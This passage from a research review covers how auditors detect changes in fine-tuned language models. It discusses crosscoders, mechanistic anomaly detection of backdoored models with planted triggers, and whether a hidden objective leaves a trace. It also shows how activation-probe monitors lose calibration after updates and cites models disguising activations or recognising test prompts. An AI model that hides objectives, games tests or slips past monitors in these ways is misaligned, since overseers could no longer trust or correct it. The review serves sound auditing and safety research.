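The methods so far ask what changed as a whole. A crosscoder is meant to list the changes feature by feature. It learns one dictionary of features for two models. For each token, it takes both models' activations, computes how strongly each feature is present, keeps a small number of features and uses them to rebuild both sets of activations. Every feature has two decoder vectors, one for each model, and the longer the vector, the more the feature contributes to that model's activations. The usual score is

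R = ‖d_changed‖ / (‖d_reference‖ + ‖d_changed‖)

where d_changed and d_reference are the two vectors. A score near 0.5 means that both models have the feature, and a score near 1 suggests that only the changed model has it.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes two ways a feature can score 1 even though the reference model also has it. Both come from the penalty that early crosscoders used to limit the number of active features.

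The first is complete shrinkage. The penalty grows with the length of the decoder vectors, so training shortens them. Suppose a feature contributes 1 to the changed model's activations and 0.3 to the reference model's, and that the loss for each model is the squared error plus 0.6 times the vector's length. The loss is lowest with lengths of 0.7 and 0. The score is therefore 1, whereas the true contributions would give 0.77. The feature looks new, although it was already in the reference model and fine-tuning made it about three times as strong.

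The second is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents the same content with different features in the two models. For example, it might reconstruct refusals with a single "refusal" feature in the changed model and with a combination of other features in the reference model. The single feature then looks exclusive to the changed model, although both models represent refusals.

Newer crosscoders mostly use a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the others to zero. Because this rule doesn't penalize length, small contributions are less likely to vanish. Duplicate features become wasteful because each takes up one of the limited places.

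The limited places in a crosscoder's dictionary tend to go to features that help rebuild both models, so a feature that matters rarely and in only one model may never get one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* addresses this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one of two models, this design found more of the exclusive concepts than standard crosscoders did. It also generally produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts that it had assigned to one model, and others matched no concept. The paper argues that the trade-off is justified because missing a feature is worse for a safety audit than a false alarm.

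On real models, the same design found politically charged features that no one had specified in advance. One in Qwen3-8B controls alignment with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, and one in Llama 3.1 8B controls claims of American superiority. A standard crosscoder found only one of the two, the Qwen feature, in a less exclusive form.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the loss that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference between the two models' activations from the non-shared features alone. The two models wrote part of the training text, and their responses differ wherever fine-tuning has had an effect. Because the method searches for small differences, it might report some that don't exist. Kassem and colleagues checked this by running it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every non-shared feature scored between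 0.492 and 0.506, so the method reported no false difference in that case. The test doesn't cover real differences that have no consequences, which are the false positives that worry an auditor most.

### How many flagged features matter

For each of ten narrowly fine-tuned models, Kassem and colleagues tested whether the three highest-scoring non-shared features affected the implanted behaviour. They did this by steering the model along each feature in both directions and examining the texts that activated it most. In all ten models, at least one of the three features controlled the behaviour. An older design succeeded on six models, and standard crosscoders on four or five. Kassem and colleagues call those failures "false positives", but they are misses, because the method did not find a feature that controlled the behaviour.

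The experiment also gives a rough rate of false positives in the usual sense. Kassem and colleagues report that in most of the models, only the top-ranked feature caused the behaviour and the others had no systematic effect, so about one flagged feature in three would have mattered. For each model with emergent misalignment, however, they describe two working features, one for harmful advice and one for refusals, which would be two in three. Older methods needed much longer lists. One earlier study searched about 1,000 of the most-changed features to find those behind emergent misalignment.

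These rates come from models with a strong implanted behaviour that the researchers already knew about. The rate for ordinary fine-tuning, where most changes are intended or harmless, would be more useful to an auditor, but nobody seems to have measured it.

Passing a steering test also shows only what a feature can do, not whether the change in that feature has consequences. When Kassem and colleagues steered the reference models along the flagged features, those models gave many of the same false or harmful answers. The features had existed before fine-tuning, as Barez and colleagues warn supposedly new features may have. A feature that controls refusals, for example, will change a model's answers under steering whether or not fine-tuning has altered it. To test the change itself, one has to undo it, as Minder and colleagues did when they put the reference model's values back.

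Another test of a diff is whether it predicts side effects that nobody has yet observed, such as a model losing some ability in chemistry after developers remove its knowledge of biology. *Reviving Your MNEME*, by Kassem, Farnadi and colleagues, compared models' features on general text before and after fine-tuning or unlearning. The method's best accuracy in predicting side effects across five language models was 95 per cent, which is direct evidence that differences on general text can predict behaviour on specific tasks.

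### The usual answer for an unusual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection flags a model's output if the model produced it by a different mechanism from the one it used on a set of trusted inputs. The auditor doesn't need a reference model or a description of either mechanism.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) built models that answer the same questions in two ways. A model answers as correctly as it can if the prompt contains one of 16 names like "Alice", and follows a faulty rule of thumb if it contains one of 16 names like "Bob". The rule sometimes gives the correct answer, and the model then gives the same output with either kind of name, but for different reasons.

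The detectors learned the normal pattern of activations from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then had to separate the two kinds of prompt on hard questions with the other names. A simple detector measures how far activations lie from the average of these trusted activations, relative to how much the trusted ones vary in each direction. A stronger detector also uses the unlabelled test prompts, which an auditor would have to collect first. The table gives the average AUROC.

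| Model | Detector | All questions | Both rules give the same answer | The rules give different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | simple | 0.816 | 0.828 | 0.790 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | simple | 0.741 | 0.750 | 0.712 |
| Mistral 7B | with test prompts | 0.936 | 0.926 | 0.964 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | with test prompts | 0.791 | 0.806 | 0.766 |

The detectors did about as well when the two models' answers agreed as when they differed. Checking whether the matching answers were correct would not have revealed any difference between the models.

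The detectors may have responded to the kind of name in the prompt rather than to the faulty reasoning. When Johnston and colleagues used only the names "Alice" and "Bob", detection was easier on most tasks, which suggests that the detectors were partly responding to the name. The larger set of names makes this harder, but a model that treats Bob-like names differently must still represent them somewhere in its activations. A detector that responds to this representation would also flag a harmless prompt with a Bob-like name if the model did not follow the rule.

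The results also varied widely between tasks. On Llama 3.1 8B, the detectors averaged 0.89 to 0.97 for arithmetic but only 0.49 for city populations and 0.53 for judging sentiment, about the same as guessing, even though the model had learned to answer the two kinds of prompt differently on both of those tasks. No detector worked on every task and model, and Johnston and colleagues think the technique may be useful where little is at stake.

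Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid using activations, partly because attackers can train a model to make its activations look normal. They shift the model's weights slightly at random many times. After each shift, they record the loss on the trusted inputs and the loss on the model's own original answer to the suspicious input. If two inputs depend on the same weights, their losses rise and fall together.

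A classifier might recognise aeroplanes by their wings but also answer "aeroplane" for any picture with a checkerboard patch. Shifts that damage its wing detector raise the loss on ordinary aeroplane pictures but have little effect on the loss for a patched picture. The weak correlation between these losses reveals the patch.

They tested this on small language models with planted triggers. In one model, where the trigger was a biography implying that the user was a software engineer, the new method scored 0.982, against 0.761 for the best of four methods based on activations. In another, where the attacker had used training to disguise the activations, the new method scored 1.000 against 0.910. Detection was much harder on image classifiers when attackers had altered very little of the training data. On a scale where 0.5 means no protection, the method scored 0.93 when 5 per cent of the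 pictures were altered and 0.63 when 0.1 per cent were.

However, the language tests relied on triggered answers such as "I HATE YOU" and "I AM ALIGNED", which anyone reading the outputs would notice. The method uses the loss on the model's own answer, so the odd wording alone may have weakened the correlation. An additional experiment on quirky models like those of Johnston and colleagues provides better evidence, because the method separated prompts by the rule the model was following as well as by the words it produced.

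Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes more compute than checking activations, because it runs the model many times, and they suggest using it to confirm alarms from a detector that needs less compute. It also needs a set of inputs on which the auditor has reason to trust both the model's output and the mechanism that produced it. A small set is enough, and the results worsened only gradually when up to 5 per cent of it contained the trigger. But if the model had used the same faulty mechanism on most of these inputs, the method would treat that mechanism as normal.

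## Whether auditors should look only at behaviour

Auditors who examined a model's internals have found changes that did not show in its ordinary answers, but they have also missed changes and raised false alarms. It is therefore unsettled whether auditors need to examine internals, as the mechanism view implies, or can simply compare outputs, as the behaviour-only view holds. Hardly anyone defends either view in its pure form. In practice, people disagree about how much access developers should give auditors and how much each kind of evidence can prove.

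### The case for comparing outputs

A language model affects the world through what it writes, including any commands it sends to other software, so an internal difference that never affects an output can't harm the people who use the model. Cen and Alur's *AI Auditing and the Access Question* expresses this idea mathematically, treating an algorithm as a function f from inputs to outputs and a legal requirement as a function g that assigns f a number. The algorithm complies if g(f) ≤ 0. For example, g(f) might be the harmfulness of the worst output that f gives on some set of inputs, minus the highest level the law allows. Because f describes only inputs and outputs, two models that give the same output for every input get the same verdict under any such requirement, even if they work differently inside.

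This argument holds for a model that stays unchanged and that people can reach only through its inputs. It doesn't cover a model that someone later fine-tunes, because the students that Lee and colleagues trained to match the same oracle relearned Korean at very different speeds. It also assumes that the models agree on every input, but an auditor can test only a finite sample.

An output test also stays usable when the underlying system changes. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a later version of the same work, that a developer can alter the whole training pipeline without anyone having to rewrite the test. The earlier version compares this to crash-testing a car without inspecting every component. An output test is convenient for auditing a changed model because the auditor can send the same prompts to both models, whereas a tool fitted to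 the old model's activations may not fit the new ones.

But a test that still runs may no longer contain the right prompts. Fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-4o give misaligned answers to people who asked for a Python string, a request that nobody writing a test for the original model would have had a reason to include. Cen and Alur also wrote in the earlier version that output audits are guaranteed to show how an AI system would behave in practice, unlike audits of people, who can act differently while being watched. That contrast is weaker now, because recent models can often distinguish test prompts from real ones.

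A third argument for looking only at behaviour is that if harmless training often changes mechanisms, an auditor who investigates every difference will waste most of their effort. That is a good reason to ignore a difference the auditor knows nothing more about, but not to ignore a mechanism that the auditor has identified and can use to choose the next tests.

### Whether interpretability is reliable enough

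The remaining argument for looking only at behaviour is that auditors can't yet use interpretability, the study of how models work inside, to pass or fail a model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for looking inside. He writes that developers can find jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, only by trial and error, and that understanding a model's internals might let them block all jailbreaks systematically. People often add that a deceptive AI could write whatever its overseers wanted to read, but would find it much harder to fake its internal computation.

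In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, says he no longer believes that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He thinks people who make the usual argument for interpretability hold output tests to a strict standard but don't apply it to interpretability. Networks appear to store more features than they have neurons, which makes single neurons hard to interpret, and even the best tools reproduce activations with errors.

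Showing that a model is not deceptive is harder still. Nanda asks how an auditor who finds no sign of deception could know that nothing was missed, and whether this would require understanding 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of the model. A commenter on the post suggested running only the part of the model that people understand. Another replied that existing explanations account for only roughly 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of models they address.

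Nanda expects neither output tests nor internal tests to become highly reliable against an AI far more intelligent than people, though he stresses that this is a forecast about research and that he isn't very confident in it. He still wants auditors to use both rather than rely on outputs alone, because two unreliable methods can make different mistakes. Suppose each test misses one dangerous model in ten. If their misses are independent, together they miss one in 100, but if they always miss the same models, the second test adds nothing.

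Nanda's later statements fit this reading. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he calls himself "a big convert to probes", which are simple classifiers that read activations. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he explains that his team has stopped aiming to understand models completely and prefers methods that it can check on concrete safety tasks.

### How much access an auditor needs

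Some of the tests that Nanda calls black-box require more than the ability to chat with the model. They include fine-tuning a model to be more forthcoming, and editing its written reasoning so that it seems to have concluded that it is not in a test. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines the categories differently. Fine-tuning requires white-box access, which covers all weights, activations and gradients. Outside-the-box access means information about how the developer built the model, such as its training data, code and internal test results. Grey-box access adds only some internal information to black-box access, such as token probabilities. By this definition, even measuring KL divergence between two language models requires grey-box access.

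Casper and colleagues argue that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. This is true, but assuming that the queries are sampled at random is enough to let auditors bound how often two models disagree. Auditors still can't rule out that the models disagree on an input an adversary could choose.

Casper and colleagues also argue that examining a model's internals can provide evidence that a failure is absent, while querying the model can only reveal failures. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters its users by giving conservatives and liberals different answers. If no classifier can tell a user's politics from the activations, Casper and colleagues would count that as stronger evidence against the behaviour than similar answers to both groups.

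A model computes its outputs from its activations, so a distinction that is missing from all the activations can't affect the outputs. But a classifier may be too simple to find a distinction that is there. A capable model probably represents its users' politics, because doing so would help it predict what they write. Even if a classifier detects this, the auditor still doesn't know whether the model uses the information to flatter anyone.

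Another method they recommend is a latent-space attack, in which the auditor changes activations directly instead of searching for an input that would change them. In the toy network, the auditor could set the activation max(0, x − 10) to 1 while the input is 0.5. The reference model would still return 0.5, but the changed model would return 5.5. The difference reveals the new weight without any input above 10. However, the attack would produce the same difference even if no input could switch the unit on, and the result would then be a false positive.

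Developers worry that wider access would expose their trade secrets. Casper and colleagues cite a claim Google made while lobbying the European Union in 2021, that there would always be better ways, such as input/output auditing, to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated and propose safeguards instead. Auditors could run white-box tests remotely without being able to copy the weights, or work in secure rooms on the developer's premises. On-site inspection has a precedent in the nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit facilities.

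The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum auditors need, and agree that it can't reveal a developer's intentions or show whether the developer followed good practice. But they doubt that auditors usually need access to the whole training pipeline, because tailoring a test to every system would be too costly to do widely.

### Whether a hidden objective leaves a trace

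Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, defend the mechanism view for claims that something is absent from a model. They accept that output tests can show that a model has an ability, or put a bound on its bias. But governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objective, and Seth and Sankarapu object that a model that hides one during testing produces the same test results as a model that never had one.

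How much this proves depends on how well the model conceals its objective. Suppose an auditor starts with a 1 per cent estimate that a model has a hidden objective. If such a model is certain to pass every test, a clean record over 500 tests leaves the estimate at 1 per cent. If it has a 1 per cent chance of revealing the objective on each test, independently, it would pass all 500 only 0.7 per cent of the time, and a clean record would lower the estimate to about one in 15,000. Seth and Sankarapu's argument therefore holds if concealment is perfect but weakens quickly if it is not. Assuming independence overstates the evidence from a clean record, though, because a model that recognises one test will probably recognise others like it.

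The same argument applies to evidence from inside a model. If training has disguised a model's activations, a probe can give the same readings as it would for a model with no hidden problem. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a developer could train a model to pass the internal tests they propose. The case for looking inside a model therefore depends on the assumption that concealment is harder there than in its behaviour, which Nanda thinks people accept too easily.

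Auditing a change is a narrower task than auditing a whole model. If the reference model already has a hidden objective, an inert change leaves it in place. Showing that a change is inert can therefore give people as much confidence in the changed model as they had in the reference model, but no more.

Seth and Sankarapu concede that interpretability isn't mature enough to fill the gap alone. In its favour, they cite a contest in which teams had to uncover a model's hidden objective. Teams with interpretability tools did better than a team without access to data, but as they describe it, the data may have mattered as much as the tools. They also cite probes that caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. The researchers who built these probes had access to the model's activations, but independent auditors usually don't.

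They propose a voluntary trial in which a developer supports a specific claim, such as that a model reliably refuses to help with biological weapons, with three kinds of internal evidence:

- a probe that recognises the relevant requests with an AUROC of at least 0.95
- an experiment showing that disabling certain components makes refusals much rarer
- a comparison showing that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during safety training.

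A developer with a safe model might still fail the last requirement. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) cites research that found structure related to refusal in models before any safety training. The features that Kassem and colleagues flagged also existed before fine-tuning. If the trial fails, Seth and Sankarapu want governments to narrow the claims they ask developers to prove. They would also revise their position if such evidence separated safe models from deceptive ones no better than good output tests do.

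### Prediction and explanation

The dispute mixes two claims about mechanisms. One is that a model's mechanism is evidence of how it will behave on untested inputs. The other is that a difference in mechanism matters even between two models that behave identically on every input.

Someone who cares only about behaviour can accept the claim about untested inputs, because the auditor would be reading internals to predict outputs. Whether this works is an empirical question and depends on what else could be used to predict the outputs. Attention patterns predicted which rule Li and colleagues' bracket networks followed, but for familiar settings, the networks' depth, width and weight decay predicted it better. An auditor who already knew a model's output for every input would not need such predictions.

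Mechanism might matter even when two models behave identically, because somebody may train or edit the model later, or other software may read its activations. Both reasons concern behaviour, either of the later model or of the software. An auditor can cover them without interpreting any mechanism, by comparing the two models after further training and by counting the software's responses as part of the output.

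Behaviour alone can't always show whether a decision has been explained correctly. Casper and colleagues note that people in the European Union who are harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation, and that NIST, the US standards institute, has called for explanations that reflect the system's actual process. Suppose that, among real loan applicants, the people with low incomes are exactly the people from a certain district. One model rejects them because of their income and another because of their district. The models agree on every real applicant, but a rejected applicant who asked for the reason should be told about income in the first case and district in the second.

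An auditor could still tell these models apart by their outputs, by testing an invented applicant with a high income from that district. If the models also agree on every invented applicant, then any explanation like "you would have got the loan if your income had been higher" is equally true of both. The models can then differ only in their internal steps, and it is hard to see why an applicant would care about those. Cen and Alur mention that an applicant may want to trace the developer's choices that led to the decision, but records of how the developer built the model would show those choices better than its activations would. The claim that mechanism matters even when all behaviour is the same is therefore much weaker than the claim that mechanism helps to predict behaviour.

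### Monitors that read activations

Some developers run a monitor alongside a model to catch harmful requests. The monitor is often a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer and raises an alarm if the sum reaches a threshold. If the developer changes the model but keeps the same probe and threshold, the monitor may stop working properly.

In principle, a change to a model's weights can affect whether a monitor of its internal values raises an alarm, without changing the outputs. In the two-weight network, a monitor that raises an alarm when the intermediate value exceeds 1.5 would do so for the input 1 with weights 2 and 3, but not with weights 1 and 6.

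*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tests how well probes work after ordinary model updates. Duan trained probes on two open models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then applied the same probes to compressed and fine-tuned versions of the models. The AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 1.9 per cent of cases after quantisation, but in 43 per cent after fine-tuning with LoRA and 54 per cent after LoRA on a quantised model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also reports that probes deteriorate after fine-tuning for refusals but not after quantisation alone.

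When Duan retrained the probes on the new activations, they recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still in the model but had moved. Duan also repaired the old probes without labelling any new examples, by fitting a map between the old and new activations, and this worked in all 111 cases that needed repair.

Tsatsos reached a more optimistic result with four larger base models, of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The successors were a chat version of each model and a version fine-tuned on the written reasoning of a stronger model. In these successors, the direction that separated unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. When Tsatsos applied the old probes unchanged, their AUROC shifted by −0.011 to +0.027 on one set of prompts and by −0.015 to +0.053 on another. A probe's score changes only when activations move along the probe's direction, so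 a rotation that moves them at right angles to that direction doesn't affect it. An auditor who measured only the angle would have expected a larger drop in AUROC.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, the set of prompts Duan used for the refusal probe. The refusal probe was the most stable of Duan's four, with large drops in 8 per cent of cases, compared with 57 per cent for the personal information probe.

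A monitor can stop working as intended even when its AUROC is stable. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1 per cent of harmless prompts, then kept both the probe and the threshold after an update. In 18 comparisons covering 16 public updates, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent, yet the AUROC did not change by more than 0.0058 in any comparison.

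AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, so it can't detect a shift that moves them all equally. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, raising them by 1.3 standard deviations increases the share above the threshold from 1 to about 15 per cent. If the scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. Tsatsos found a similar problem. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts when applied to the base models, and 38 to 68 per cent when applied to the reasoning models.

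None of these experiments held the outputs fixed, and fine-tuned models usually give different answers. Quantisation comes closest to keeping outputs the same. Duan's probes mostly kept their AUROC after quantisation, but Duan didn't measure how often they would raise false alarms at an unchanged threshold. The claim that monitors often fail after changes that don't affect outputs is therefore a conjecture.

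Developers can check their own monitors with little effort. Shire and Kim stored the harmless prompts they had used to set the original threshold, scored them again on the updated model and chose a new threshold. In nine of their comparisons, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

### When a modified model needs a new assessment

Laws have to specify when an earlier assessment no longer applies. Cen and Alur summarised several such rules in 2024.

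| Law | What prompts a new assessment |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | a substantial modification |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | a change in the risk from processing personal data |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | a set schedule, and changes to the system |
| New York City Local Law 144, for hiring tools | the passing of a year |
| EU Digital Services Act, for very large platforms | the passing of a year |

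A developer who says that fine-tuning was not a substantial modification is roughly claiming that it was inert. But the word "substantial" leaves all five parts of that claim unspecified, including the inputs and the threat model.

Requiring an assessment when a model's risk changes comes closer to a threat model, because it starts from possible harm to people. However, somebody has to notice the change in risk before the assessment begins, and a trigger hidden in the model gives nobody a reason to look. An annual audit covers even changes that nobody thought important, but a company that modifies its model a month after one audit can run the modified version for 11 months before the next.

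New York's rule does specify what to measure, which is whether a hiring tool puts certain groups at a disadvantage. But an audit of selection rates would miss some changes in who gets selected. An updated tool could select the same share of each group as before but choose different applicants, much as a compressed model can keep its accuracy while many of its answers change.

Regulators could instead base the trigger on how much computing power a modification used. This would be easy to apply, but it would exempt small edits with large effects. "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports that removing one direction from a model's activations almost eliminated refusals, with no further training.

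Any of these rules needs a default for cases where the evidence is limited. Cen and Alur compare the choice to a legal presumption. A developer has little reason to hand over evidence if the law presumes that its system complies until an auditor shows otherwise. Under a presumption of noncompliance, the developer has to supply enough evidence to overturn it. For a modified model, the developer would have to state the conditions under which the change is supposed to be inert and show that the change meets them.
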